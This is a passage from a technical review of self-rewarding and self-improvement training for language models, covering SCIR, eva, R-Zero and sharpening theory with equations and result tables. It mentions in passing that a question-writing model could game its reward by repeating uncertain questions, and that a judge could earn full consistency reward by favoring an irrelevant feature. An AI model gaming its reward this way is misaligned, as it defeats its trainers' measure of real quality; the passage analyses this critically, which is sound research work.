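Fu and colleagues count an update as a failure when the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most one half. They show that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over the rounds. By "poor" they mean a model that spreads its probability over many answers, so a model that is confidently wrong from the start would pass their test.

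### Making two judges in one model agree

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's implicit reward and its prompted judge disagreed on about half of pairs in ordinary self-rewarding training with Mistral 7B. On new pairs, the disagreement rate was 49.5% in the first round and 52.5% in the third. On pairs from the previous round, it stayed between 48% and 50%, even though the model had just trained on them.

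Their method, SCIR, trains the two judges to agree and uses a pair for DPO only when they do. For each prompt, two of the model's four answers, picked at random, form an unlabeled pair. Let $P$ be the probability that the first answer is better according to the implicit reward, and $Q$ the same probability according to the prompted judge. To get $Q$, the researchers average over two grading prompts and both orders of the answers. The consistency loss is

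$$
\mathbb{1}_P\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P)+H(Q)\big]+\mathbb{1}_Q\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar Q)+H(P)\big].
$$

- $\mathbb{1}_P$ is 1 if the implicit reward gives one of the two answers a probability above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{1}_Q$ applies the same rule to the prompted judge.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
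- $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when a judge is undecided.
- A bar marks a value that the training step treats as fixed.

The total loss adds this term to the DPO loss, which applies only to pairs where both judges prefer the same answer. The labels come from the current model at each training step, so a pair can gain, lose or change its label within a round.

Zhou and colleagues describe the first bracket as a divergence plus an entropy, but the entropies cancel and leave

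$$
-Q\log\bar P-(1-Q)\log(1-\bar P).
$$

If $\bar P$ is 0.8, this expression is smallest at $Q=1$, not at 0.8. A confident verdict from one judge therefore pushes the other towards certainty, nearly the opposite of CREAM's effect. Minimising the expression avoids the trivial solution in which both judges agree by being uncertain about everything, but it can also spread a confident mistake from one judge to the other.

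The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The outside judge is Skywork-Reward, a separate model trained to score answers.

| Model | Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| | Outside judge | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| | SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |
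| Mistral 7B Instruct | SCIR | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 |

With SCIR, the first model gained 3.7, 4.0 and 6.4 points, showing no sign of levelling off in three rounds. The Instruct model gained 6.8 and 6.0 points and then only 0.2. With a prompted judge alone, both models ended up close to where they started. The run with implicit rewards alone kept improving after round one, while CREAM's baseline, which uses the same kind of score, got worse. Self-scoring by implicit reward therefore does not always lead to decline, at least on a chat test over three rounds.

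SCIR achieved this even though its pairs should differ less in quality. Under the normal distribution assumed earlier, two random answers differ by $1.13s$ on average, compared with $2.06s$ for the best and worst of four. More reliable labels might have made up for the smaller gap.

One of SCIR's two grading prompts is AlpacaEval's own, however, so the model trained to satisfy a judge with the same instructions as the benchmark's grader. This could help explain why it beat the run trained with a strong outside judge by 9 points. A similar concern applies to MT-Bench, because the other grading prompt comes from the researchers who created that benchmark. SCIR's score there rose from 5.39 to 6.18 out of 10, while the outside-judge run ended at 5.80. GSM8K accuracy did not improve.

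SCIR also trained its prompted judge on human preference pairs, whereas the ordinary method's judge learned from Llama 3 70B's grades. Unlike the ordinary method, SCIR penalized length in later rounds. The Instruct model's answers averaged 2,161 characters after three rounds of SCIR and 2,871 after ordinary training.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round for the first model, leaving out one component at a time. The win rate was 22.69% without the consistency loss, 22.43% without the dynamic selection of pairs, and 23.44% without the length penalty. The full method scored 24.92%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. All of these runs started from 18.49%, so most of the gain remained when any one component was removed, and no single component clearly explains it.

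Agreement was at least somewhat informative in these experiments. On RewardBench, pairs on which the two judges agreed had more accurate labels than either judge produced alone. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$ and their errors are independent, the accuracy on agreed pairs is

$$
\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}.
$$

If two judges with accuracies of 60% and 70% made independent errors, they would be right on 78% of the pairs where they agreed. If the first judge's accuracy were only 50%, that figure would stay at 70%. Training the judges on each other's verdicts should make their errors less independent, so agreement should become weaker evidence over time that a label is correct. With the Instruct model, accuracy on agreed pairs nonetheless rose from round to round under SCIR, while it gradually fell under ordinary self-rewarding training.

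### Later methods that reward consistency

More recent methods make consistency part of the reward. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have Qwen3 8B write four answers to a prompt and compare every pair four times, twice in each order. Each answer's reward is its share of wins, adjusted for length. Each verdict receives +1 if it fits the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it, so the model learns to judge as well as to answer. The model is trained by reinforcement learning on fresh answers rather than fixed preference pairs.

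After a few dozen training steps, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Ordinary self-rewarding training reached 51.29% and Meta-Rewarding 54.73%, both without their usual fine-tuning on seed examples. But a judge that always preferred the same irrelevant feature would rank responses with perfect consistency and earn the full reward. The win rate is adjusted for one such feature, length. A single final score also can't show whether the gains would last longer than with other methods.

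*ConsistRM* (2026) uses consistency to train a judge that writes out its evaluations, without human labels. It reports benchmark gains of 1.3 points for Qwen3 14B and 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model on reasoning problems when the intermediate steps of its different solutions are consistent.

No one seems to have independently replicated CREAM. Zhou and colleagues discuss it but did not run it, and Ou and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. The evidence that it outperforms a fixed amount of label smoothing is therefore limited to two rounds of training with two models.

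## When prompts stop separating good answers from bad, and how to make harder ones

CREAM and SCIR change how training uses the model's labels. But if all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, even a perfect judge can't turn them into a useful preference pair. Some researchers therefore select prompts whose answers still differ in quality, rewrite existing prompts, or train a model to write harder ones. These methods raise scores, but most of the gain usually comes in the first round or two. In the best-documented case, the model's own labels also became less accurate as the questions got harder.

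### How often a prompt gives a usable pair

A prompt is informative if the model's own answers to it differ in quality. For tasks with right and wrong answers, let $p$ be the model's success rate on the prompt, which is the chance that one sampled answer is right. All $K$ answers are right with probability $p^K$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of getting at least one of each is

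$$
1-p^K-(1-p)^K.
$$

| Success rate $p$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ | $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With eight answers per prompt, 5,000 prompts yield about 4,960 pairs if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 390 if it succeeds 99% of the time. The formula is symmetric in success and failure, so prompts that the model fails 99% of the time yield just as few pairs.

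The average success rate can hide this problem. If a model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but no prompt produces both a right and a wrong answer to pair.

Open-ended answers differ by degree, so the relevant quantity is the spread in their quality, $s$. A prompt is uninformative when $s$ is small compared with the judge's errors. The number of preference pairs doesn't show whether this has happened, so the prompts in the Mistral runs by Zhou and colleagues could have stopped being informative even though the number of pairs held steady.

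### Who wrote the prompts in the original experiments

In the original experiments, Yuan and colleagues had a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, write the new prompts in advance to save time. One possible explanation for the plateau, that the trained model writes its own prompts and they become repetitive or too easy, therefore does not apply to those experiments. For each new prompt, they gave Llama 2-Chat eight examples, six from the human seed set and two that a model had written. They then filtered out prompts that were too similar to existing ones.

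The trained models were tested as prompt writers in only 30 cases. All of them wrote new instructions every time, but after preference training they often answered the instructions too. This small test suggests that the models can write their own prompts, but it doesn't show that those prompts would stay useful over several rounds.

CREAM and Temporal Self-Rewarding took their prompts from existing collections and divided them among the rounds, so self-written prompts cannot explain their baselines' results either.

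The choice of prompts may still have limited what the models learned. In the original experiments, the new prompts were similar to the human seed prompts, which included few reasoning tasks. Over two rounds, the MT-Bench score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose by 0.34 on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.55 for the other categories. Yuan and colleagues think the seed prompts probably explain the smaller gain.

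### A plateau that more data removed

Prompts can stop separating good answers from bad because the model has already trained on them, or because new prompts are no harder than the old ones. *RemoteZero* (2026) repeatedly trains a model on the same data, without human labels, to locate regions in satellite images. Test accuracy rose from 63.19% in the first round to 71.29% in the sixth, by which point the gains had nearly stopped.

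The researchers then doubled the accumulated data at each stage, and accuracy kept improving. They concluded that the earlier plateau came mainly from limited data. This is fairly direct evidence that running out of new prompts can cause a plateau, but the larger dataset may also have meant more training, which could explain part of the improvement. The new prompts also came from an existing dataset, so the result does not show that a model could have written equally useful ones itself.

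For chat models, the best evidence comes from experiments that compare new human prompts with rewritten ones.

### eva: rewriting the prompts with the largest score gaps

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called eva, which measures how informative a prompt is by the gap between the scores of the model's best and worst answers. The gap is small if the answers are all good or all bad. A large gap means the model can give a good answer but does not do so reliably.

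In the main version, one round has these steps:

1. The current model writes six answers to every prompt, and a fixed outside reward model, ArmoRM 8B, scores them.
2. The method samples a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their score gaps.
3. A language model rewrites each selected prompt in several ways. It may add constraints, make the question more specific, require more reasoning steps, or create a new prompt on a related subject.
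4. The new training set takes 80% of its prompts from the rewritten ones and 20% from the original ones.
5. The current model answers the new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and DPO trains on the best and worst.

The paper lists both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 9B as models for rewriting prompts but doesn't make clear which one wrote the prompts behind the main results. The model in training was also Gemma 2 9B, so if Gemini wrote the prompts, the training had help from a stronger model.

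One round of DPO on 10,000 human-written prompts raised Gemma's Arena-Hard score from 41.3 to 51.6. Ye and colleagues then tried several sets of prompts for the second round.

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.01 |
| Old prompts with large gaps, not rewritten | 55.3 | 54.22 |
| Rewritten, chosen at random | 57.5 | 53.43 |
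| Rewritten, favoring small gaps | 52.3 | 53.84 |
| Rewritten, favoring large gaps (eva) | 60.1 | 55.35 |
| New human prompts | 59.8 | 55.74 |

With the same rewriting method, favoring prompts with large gaps raised the Arena-Hard score by 8.5 points, while favoring those with small gaps raised it by only 0.7. This is the best evidence that informative prompts matter. But most of eva's gain did not depend on this choice, since rewriting randomly chosen prompts raised the score by 5.9 points. Training again on old prompts with large gaps raised it by 3.7.

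Choosing prompts by the variance of their scores instead of the gap gave an Arena-Hard score of only 54.8, which is 5.3 points lower and hard to reconcile with the other results. For six answers, the gap determines the variance to within a factor of three, so the two measures should favor many of the same prompts. Variance puts more weight on extreme cases, but the difference is still surprisingly large. Some of it may be chance variation between training runs, which could affect the other comparisons too.

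Training beyond the first round changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by at most 1.6 points with any prompt set in the table, which is about the standard error of a single score. By this measure, Gemma had already leveled off, and neither new human prompts nor harder ones helped. Accuracy on GSM8K did not improve either, although eva's rewritten prompts shifted increasingly toward mathematics and coding.

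### The plateau with fresh and harder prompts

Ye and colleagues also ran more rounds with different numbers of prompts. In the table, every run starts with one round on human prompts. The eva runs then use rewritten prompts, and the others use new human prompts in every round.

| Prompts per round | Source after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | New human prompts | 51.6 | 59.8 | 61.2 | – |
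| | eva | 51.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| 20,000 | New human prompts | 53.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | – |
| | eva | 53.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| 60,000 | eva | 58.9 | 59.6 | 61.9 | – |

With 10,000 prompts per round, new human prompts raised the Arena-Hard score by 8.2 points in round two but only 1.4 in round three. Repetition does not explain the slowdown, because the model had not trained on these prompts before. Gains also shrank with eva's harder prompts, from 8.5 points in round two to 1.9 in round three and 0.2 in round four. Eva's lead over human prompts in round three was only 0.8 points, and the standard error of a single score is up to about 2 points.

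eva has a much larger advantage with 20,000 prompts per round, where the model trained on new human prompts got worse. But those three rounds used the same 60,000 prompts as the first round of the largest run, which scored 58.9. Using all the prompts at once gave a score 12 points higher than using them in three batches. The prompts themselves therefore can't be the whole explanation. The later batches used answers from newer models, and each round of training started from the previous one, so either difference could have contributed to the decline.

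Rewriting the prompts also added less complexity after the first time. On average, Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the human prompts 2.90 out of 5 for complexity, and the three successive rewrites 3.84, 3.92 and 3.98. eva's gains shrank similarly, possibly because its prompts had almost stopped getting harder.

Ye and colleagues suggest other reasons for the diminishing gains. The model may lose some of its ability to learn as training continues, or it may be unable to write good answers to the harder prompts. The reward model may also become less reliable on prompts unlike those in its own training data. To improve the answers, they tried having the model rewrite its best answer before training on it. This raised the Arena-Hard score after the first eva round from 60.1 to 61.9.

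eva did better when the model wrote new answers during training instead of preparing them all at the start of a round. Ye and colleagues combined it with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. The table shows how scores changed with the total number of prompts used in training.

| Prompts used in training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
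|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human prompts | 52.6 | 54.23 |
| 10,000 with eva | 57.3 | 55.02 |
| 20,000 with eva | 60.5 | 57.10 |
| 30,000 with eva | 62.4 | 61.04 |
| 60,000 human prompts | 62.7 | 62.91 |

eva almost matched training on 60,000 human prompts while using only 10,000 human prompts as its starting material. The length-controlled win rate was still rising at the end, unlike in the DPO runs. Rewriting can therefore reduce the need for human prompts, but the training method seems to have a large effect on how long the gains last. All these scores came from an outside reward model, so eva as tested is not self-rewarding training.

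### R-Zero: training a model to write uncertain questions

Rewriting requires an initial supply of prompts. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) removes that requirement by training one copy of a model, the Challenger, to write mathematics questions and another copy, the Solver, to solve them.

The Challenger earns a reward for questions on which the Solver is uncertain. For each question $x$, the Solver writes ten answers. If $\hat p(x)$ is the share that match the most common answer, the reward is

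$$
r(x)=1-2\left|\hat p(x)-\tfrac12\right|.
$$

The reward is highest when half the answers agree. It is 1 if five of ten match and 0.2 if nine match. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, because $\hat p(x)$ measures only how often the answers agree.

A model could exploit this reward by writing the same uncertain question over and over, so Huang and colleagues add a penalty for repetition. They group questions with similar wording and subtract each group's share of the batch from the reward. If a fifth of the questions are variations on one problem, each loses 0.2 points.

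Both models train with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes an output more probable if it gets a higher reward than the other outputs in its group. If every answer to a question gets the same reward, the Solver learns nothing from that question.

Each round has four steps:

1. The Solver stays fixed while the Challenger learns to write questions that earn a high reward.
2. The new Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
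3. A filter keeps questions on which between three and seven answers match the most common one.
4. That most common answer becomes the label, and the Solver trains to produce it.

The filter removes easy questions. It also removes many ambiguous or badly written ones, because these tend to produce scattered answers. In an experiment with Qwen3 4B, removing the filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.07 to 47.35. Removing the repetition penalty lowered it further, to 45.76, so variety among the questions mattered at least as much as filtering.

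The project page for *R-Zero* gives the average mathematics score after each round:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.18 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |

The 4B model gained 5.5 points in the first round but only 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, even though the Challenger, which writes the questions, was trained again each round. The 8B model had a similar pattern. With questions from an untrained Challenger, the 4B model reached only 44.36, so most of its first-round gain came from training the Challenger to write questions the model was unsure how to answer.

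Huang and colleagues found that in longer runs, models of every size eventually got worse, even with harder questions. Larger models improved for longer. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

### The accuracy of R-Zero's labels

The share of the Solver's labels that were correct also fell, from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, according to VentureBeat. These percentages are estimates, because a strong language model, such as GPT-4, supplied the answers used to check the labels.

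The Challenger's reward is part of the problem. Suppose every question has only two plausible answers, one right and one wrong, and the Solver answers each question nine times, so there can't be a tie.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance of both right and wrong answers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 50% |
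| 0.3 | 96% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 61% | under 1% |

Questions with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 produce the same amount of disagreement, so the Challenger earns the same reward for both. But the majority is usually right on the easier question and usually wrong on the harder one. If 86% of the questions had a success rate of 0.7 and the rest had 0.3, the labels would be 79% accurate. If the share of easier questions fell to 66%, accuracy would drop to 63%.

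A mathematics question can have many wrong answers, so if the model's mistakes are scattered, the right answer can be the most common one even when the model finds it less than half the time. Treating the most common answer as correct works badly when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

Less accurate labels probably contributed to R-Zero's slowdown, but they do not easily explain its timing. Most of the slowdown came immediately after round one, and the 4B model gained slightly more in round three than in round two. VentureBeat gives no label accuracy for round two. Researchers could test the effect of the labels directly by training on the same questions with correct labels and checking whether the gains last longer.

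### Checking answers with code or documents

A program can sometimes replace the vote. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a model write its own coding tasks and uses a Python interpreter to check the solutions. Running the code gives the correct result even when most of the model's answers are wrong. So harder questions need not make the labels less accurate, as long as code can check the answers.

In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, Absolute Zero checked answers more reliably than R-Zero but had lower average mathematics scores, with 46.42 against 49.93 on Qwen3 4B and 52.68 against 53.72 on Qwen3 8B. The subject matter may explain the difference, because R-Zero trained directly on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained on code. The comparison includes only a final score for Absolute Zero on each model, so we can't tell whether its gains lasted longer.

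*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, another method from 2025, as retrieving passages from a large collection and using them to create reasoning tasks whose answers come from the text. New documents can supply subjects that the model would not have thought of. Taking answers from the text also offers some protection against wrong labels, but only if the document is correct and the question has only one reasonable answer.

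*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* proposes R-Few, a modified version of R-Zero. R-Few gives the Challenger a few human-written questions as examples when it writes new ones. The Solver trains on questions of medium difficulty from both the human-written and model-written sets. The human examples should keep the Challenger from drifting toward strange or repetitive questions, but they do not guarantee correct labels for the questions it writes.

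In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly conclude that self-training works when a reliable check is available, as in coding and mathematics, and gets worse when it is not. This is their interpretation of a varied literature, not the result of a controlled comparison. R-Zero also shows that working in mathematics is not enough if the method checks answers only against the model's own votes.

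### How long the gains last in newer work

*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one model to write questions that are hard but possible to verify, and another to answer them by searching for information. Both improved substantially at first, but later rounds brought little or no further gain at either model size tested. The length of the answering model's responses and the variety of its output settled near the end of the first round, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it had already learned the main search and reasoning skills.

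*MM-Zero* (2026) reports longer-lasting gains with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Without outside data, Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics over three rounds of training, and average accuracy reached 56.6% after two more, with no sign of a plateau. This result contradicts the claim that such loops always stop improving after two or three rounds, but it does not show whether better questions caused the continued improvement.

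Other methods try to extend self-play beyond questions with one right answer. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) combines a question writer, a solver and a judge in one loop. This brings them closer to self-rewarding training, which has no interpreter or majority answer to rely on.

### Whether harder prompts lead to more wrong labels

The decline in R-Zero's label accuracy supports the objection that harder prompts restore contrast but make answers harder to judge. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) shows that label accuracy does not have to fall as questions get harder. Its method, EasyRL, has a model label an existing set of mathematics questions that come without answers. Over three rounds, the labels became steadily more accurate even as the method selected harder questions.

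The likely reason is that the questions existed before training began, so the model could answer more of them correctly as it improved. In R-Zero, the Challenger adapts to the Solver by looking for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree. Even as the Solver improves, it keeps getting new questions near the point where its votes are least reliable. Harder prompts seem safer when their difficulty rises more slowly than the model's ability, but this is an inference, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

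Selecting prompts by score gap has a related weakness in open-ended tasks, because a large gap can come from real differences in quality or from the judge's random error. If quality has a spread of $s$ and the error a spread of $t$, the expected gap is proportional to $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$. With six answers, a prompt with $s=1$ and $t=0$ has an expected gap of 2.53 points, all of it real. A prompt with $s=0.6$ and $t=0.8$ has the same expected gap, so eva would treat it as equally informative, but the chosen answer is on average only 0.91 points better than the rejected one.

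Having a judge grade the same answers again would help show how much of the gap between their scores is random error. If the ranking changes each time, much of it probably is. Repeated grading would not reveal the judge's bias, however, and it would slow a selection step that already takes a lot of compute.

Even so, a harder prompt can be worth some extra judging error. Suppose an ordinary prompt has $s=1/3$ and $t=0.5$, as in the earlier calculation with seven answers. The chosen answer is then 0.50 points better on average, and about 12% of pairs have the wrong label. If a harder prompt raises $s$ to 0.5, $t$ could rise to about 1.25 before the average advantage fell back to 0.50, but about 23% of pairs would then have the wrong label.

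A strong judge could probably use harder prompts well, because its errors might grow only a little. For weak self-judges, such as the two Mistral models that Zhou and colleagues tested, harder prompts would probably add more noise than useful contrast unless the judge also improved.

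## Whether the plateau is a limit of what the model already knows

The remedies so far are meant to recover preference signal lost to poor pairs, wrong labels or uninformative prompts. If that loss causes the plateau, fixing these problems should restart the gains. But the model may instead have learned everything it can from its own judgments, in which case only information from outside the model can raise the plateau.

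These explanations overlap, because a weak judge both mislabels pairs and limits what a model can learn from itself. They differ on whether gains can resume without outside information. In at least one case, further gains were possible without it. With the same self-judge and the same number of rounds, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.7% with old rejected answers and 19.9% without them, so the ordinary run had not reached the limit of the model's own judgment. There are still good theoretical reasons to expect a limit somewhere.

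### Moving probability toward answers the model already favors

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training can still help, because some of what a model contains is hard to extract by ordinary sampling.

Suppose a model starts an answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A it has three equally likely endings, and after B only one. The answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.4, twice that of any other. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with A and misses the B answer. Computing the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable in the worst case.

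Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that moves probability toward answers with a high self-reward, meaning a score that comes from the model alone. A prompted judge's grade would count, but their theorems use the log-probability under the starting model, $\pi_0$. If $y^*(x)$ is that model's most probable answer to prompt $x$, a trained model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened when

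$$
\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon.
$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the trained model gives the favored answer a probability of at least 90% on at least 95% of prompts. The definition doesn't require the favored answer to be correct.

The cost of sharpening depends on how easily the starting model produces its favored answer, which the theory measures with the coverage coefficient

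$$
C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].
$$

If the example above were typical, $C$ would be 2.5. If the favored answer appeared once in a thousand samples, $C$ would be 1,000. For methods that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities, the number of samples must grow roughly as $C/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many sampled answers achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when $\delta$ is constant. A DPO-like method needs only two answers per prompt, but its guarantee also assumes that the favored answer is more probable than the runner-up by some minimum ratio. Both results assume that the class of possible models contains the ideal trained model.

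Experiments suggest that log-probability can be a useful reward. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on answers chosen this way also improved performance in the cases the researchers tried.

Once the favored answer has nearly all the probability, more training on the same reward can change very little. Huang and colleagues proved their theorems for a fixed reward, but in self-rewarding training the judge changes every round, so the limit may move.

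### The gap between checking and producing answers

A more direct way to look for a limit is to measure how much a model's own checking could improve its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, sample 128 answers per question, have a model check each one, and keep those that pass. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of answers from model $f$, and $f_g$ is the distribution of answers left after model $g$ has filtered them, the generation-verification gap is

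$$
\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).
$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose it gets 50 of 100 answers right, and its checks accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 40 of the 60 accepted answers, or 66.7%, are right, so the gap is 16.7 points. Training that perfectly reproduced the accepted answers would raise accuracy by that much.

The gaps measured in practice were smaller. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 7B answered 53.2% of questions correctly and had a gap of 4.1 points when it reasoned in writing before giving a yes-or-no verdict. The 72B version answered 74.6% correctly and had a gap of 3.6 points. With repeated filtering and training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

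This is strong evidence that self-improvement can use up its own signal quickly. A large first gain can also be misleading. The 7B and 14B models improved more in round one than their gaps could explain, because fine-tuning taught them to put answers in the required format.

On some tasks, models have almost nothing to gain from judging their own answers. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every model size, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% but had a gap of 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps near zero, apparently because they couldn't check solutions either, even though checking a sudoku is easier than solving it.

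The gap depends on how the model checks answers, so a gap near zero does not prove that the model has nothing left to learn from its own judgment. For Qwen-2 7B, the gap was 4.7 points when the model judged answers directly, and 2.4 or 2.0 with two kinds of written reasoning. Keeping only answers that passed all three checks raised it to 5.5. Song and colleagues did not test whether combining checks would restart improvement in a model that had already leveled off.

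Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this idea into a curve. They let $U_s$ be the average negative log-probability of one sampled answer, and $U_v$ the same quantity for the answer the model selects from several. Lower values mean more confidence. If $G=U_s-U_v$, their approximate equations are

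$$
\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b),
$$

where $t$ is training time, $\alpha>\beta\ge 0$, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. Both quantities then approach their limits exponentially. If $b=0$, $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, and the starting values are 1.0 and 0.7, both end at 0.4.

Sun and colleagues found that exponential curves fit their training runs well. But their equations assume that progress is proportional to the remaining gap, apart from a constant, so a good fit does not show why the gap closed. The curve could look the same if the preference signal faded because the model's answers became more alike. They also used the model's confidence to measure its ability, so a model that became confident in wrong answers would appear to improve.

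### What the January 2026 guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the theory of sharpening to repeated rounds. Fu and colleagues use the current model's log-probability as the reward. For each prompt, the model samples two answers, and a DPO-like regression fits the difference in their implicit rewards to the difference in their log-probabilities. The method uses no prompted judge and no chosen or rejected labels.

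After $T$ rounds with $n$ training examples each, the main theorem states that, with high probability,

$$
\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.
$$

- $y_T^*(x)$ is the final model's own most probable answer.
- $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, defined in the same way as $C$ above.
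- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most probable answer, over all prompts and rounds.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, of the most probable answer over the runner-up.
- The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem applies to any class of models that contains the ideal update, provided that $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive. Fu and colleagues also work out the result for linear softmax models, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\varphi(x,y)\cdot\theta)$ and $\varphi$ is a fixed list of numerical features. They leave open the case of transformers, which learn their features during training.

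The bound falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many examples would halve it. The term with $\kappa_0$, which represents the influence of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Each extra round multiplies that term by $q$, which is about 0.30 when $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$.

A made-up error curve, $0.3^T+0.05$ after round $T$, has the same general shape. Over four rounds the error is 0.35, 0.14, 0.077 and 0.058, so round two lowers it by 0.21, round three by 0.063 and round four by 0.019. Each round removes 70% of the remaining error above the 0.05 floor. The early rounds therefore bring most of the gain, even though the process works just as well in later rounds and no signal is lost.

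Fu and colleagues connect their theorem to experiments in which early gains are followed by a plateau, but the connection is weak. By definition, $c$ is no larger than the starting model's top probability on any prompt, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term that decays is therefore never larger than the one that stays, even when $T=1$, and extra rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

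Another problem is that the bound is uninformative for long answers. If an answer has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its total probability is about $2\times10^{-14}$. With $c$ that small, the bound is far above 1 for any realistic number of examples, and the second term hardly decays.

The reported scores only partly fit an exponential curve. The five models in the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper gained an average of 5.7, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.2 points of length-controlled win rate. If each gain had been a third of the one before, the last two would have been about 0.6 and 0.2. The standard error of each average gain is up to 0.9 points, so the scores don't rule out an exponential curve. The *Meta-Rewarding* baseline fits less well because its gains grew for three rounds, then almost disappeared in the fourth.

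### Whether the limit view predicts decline

A model that approaches its limit smoothly should level off, but if the model's own preferences define that limit, its real accuracy can fall along the way.

The ideal update with $b=1$, described earlier, squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose every prompt has one right and one wrong answer. The model starts with a probability of 0.70 for the right answer on half the prompts and 0.48 on the other half, where the wrong answer is slightly more likely.

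| Probability of the right answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the model favors it | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompts where the model favors the wrong answer | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Average accuracy | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Training strengthens the strong preferences first, and most of the early change is improvement. The weak, mistaken preferences take longer to reduce accuracy, which peaks in round two and then falls toward 0.50, the share of prompts on which the model favored the right answer from the start. The judge's preferences never change, and no new kind of error appears.

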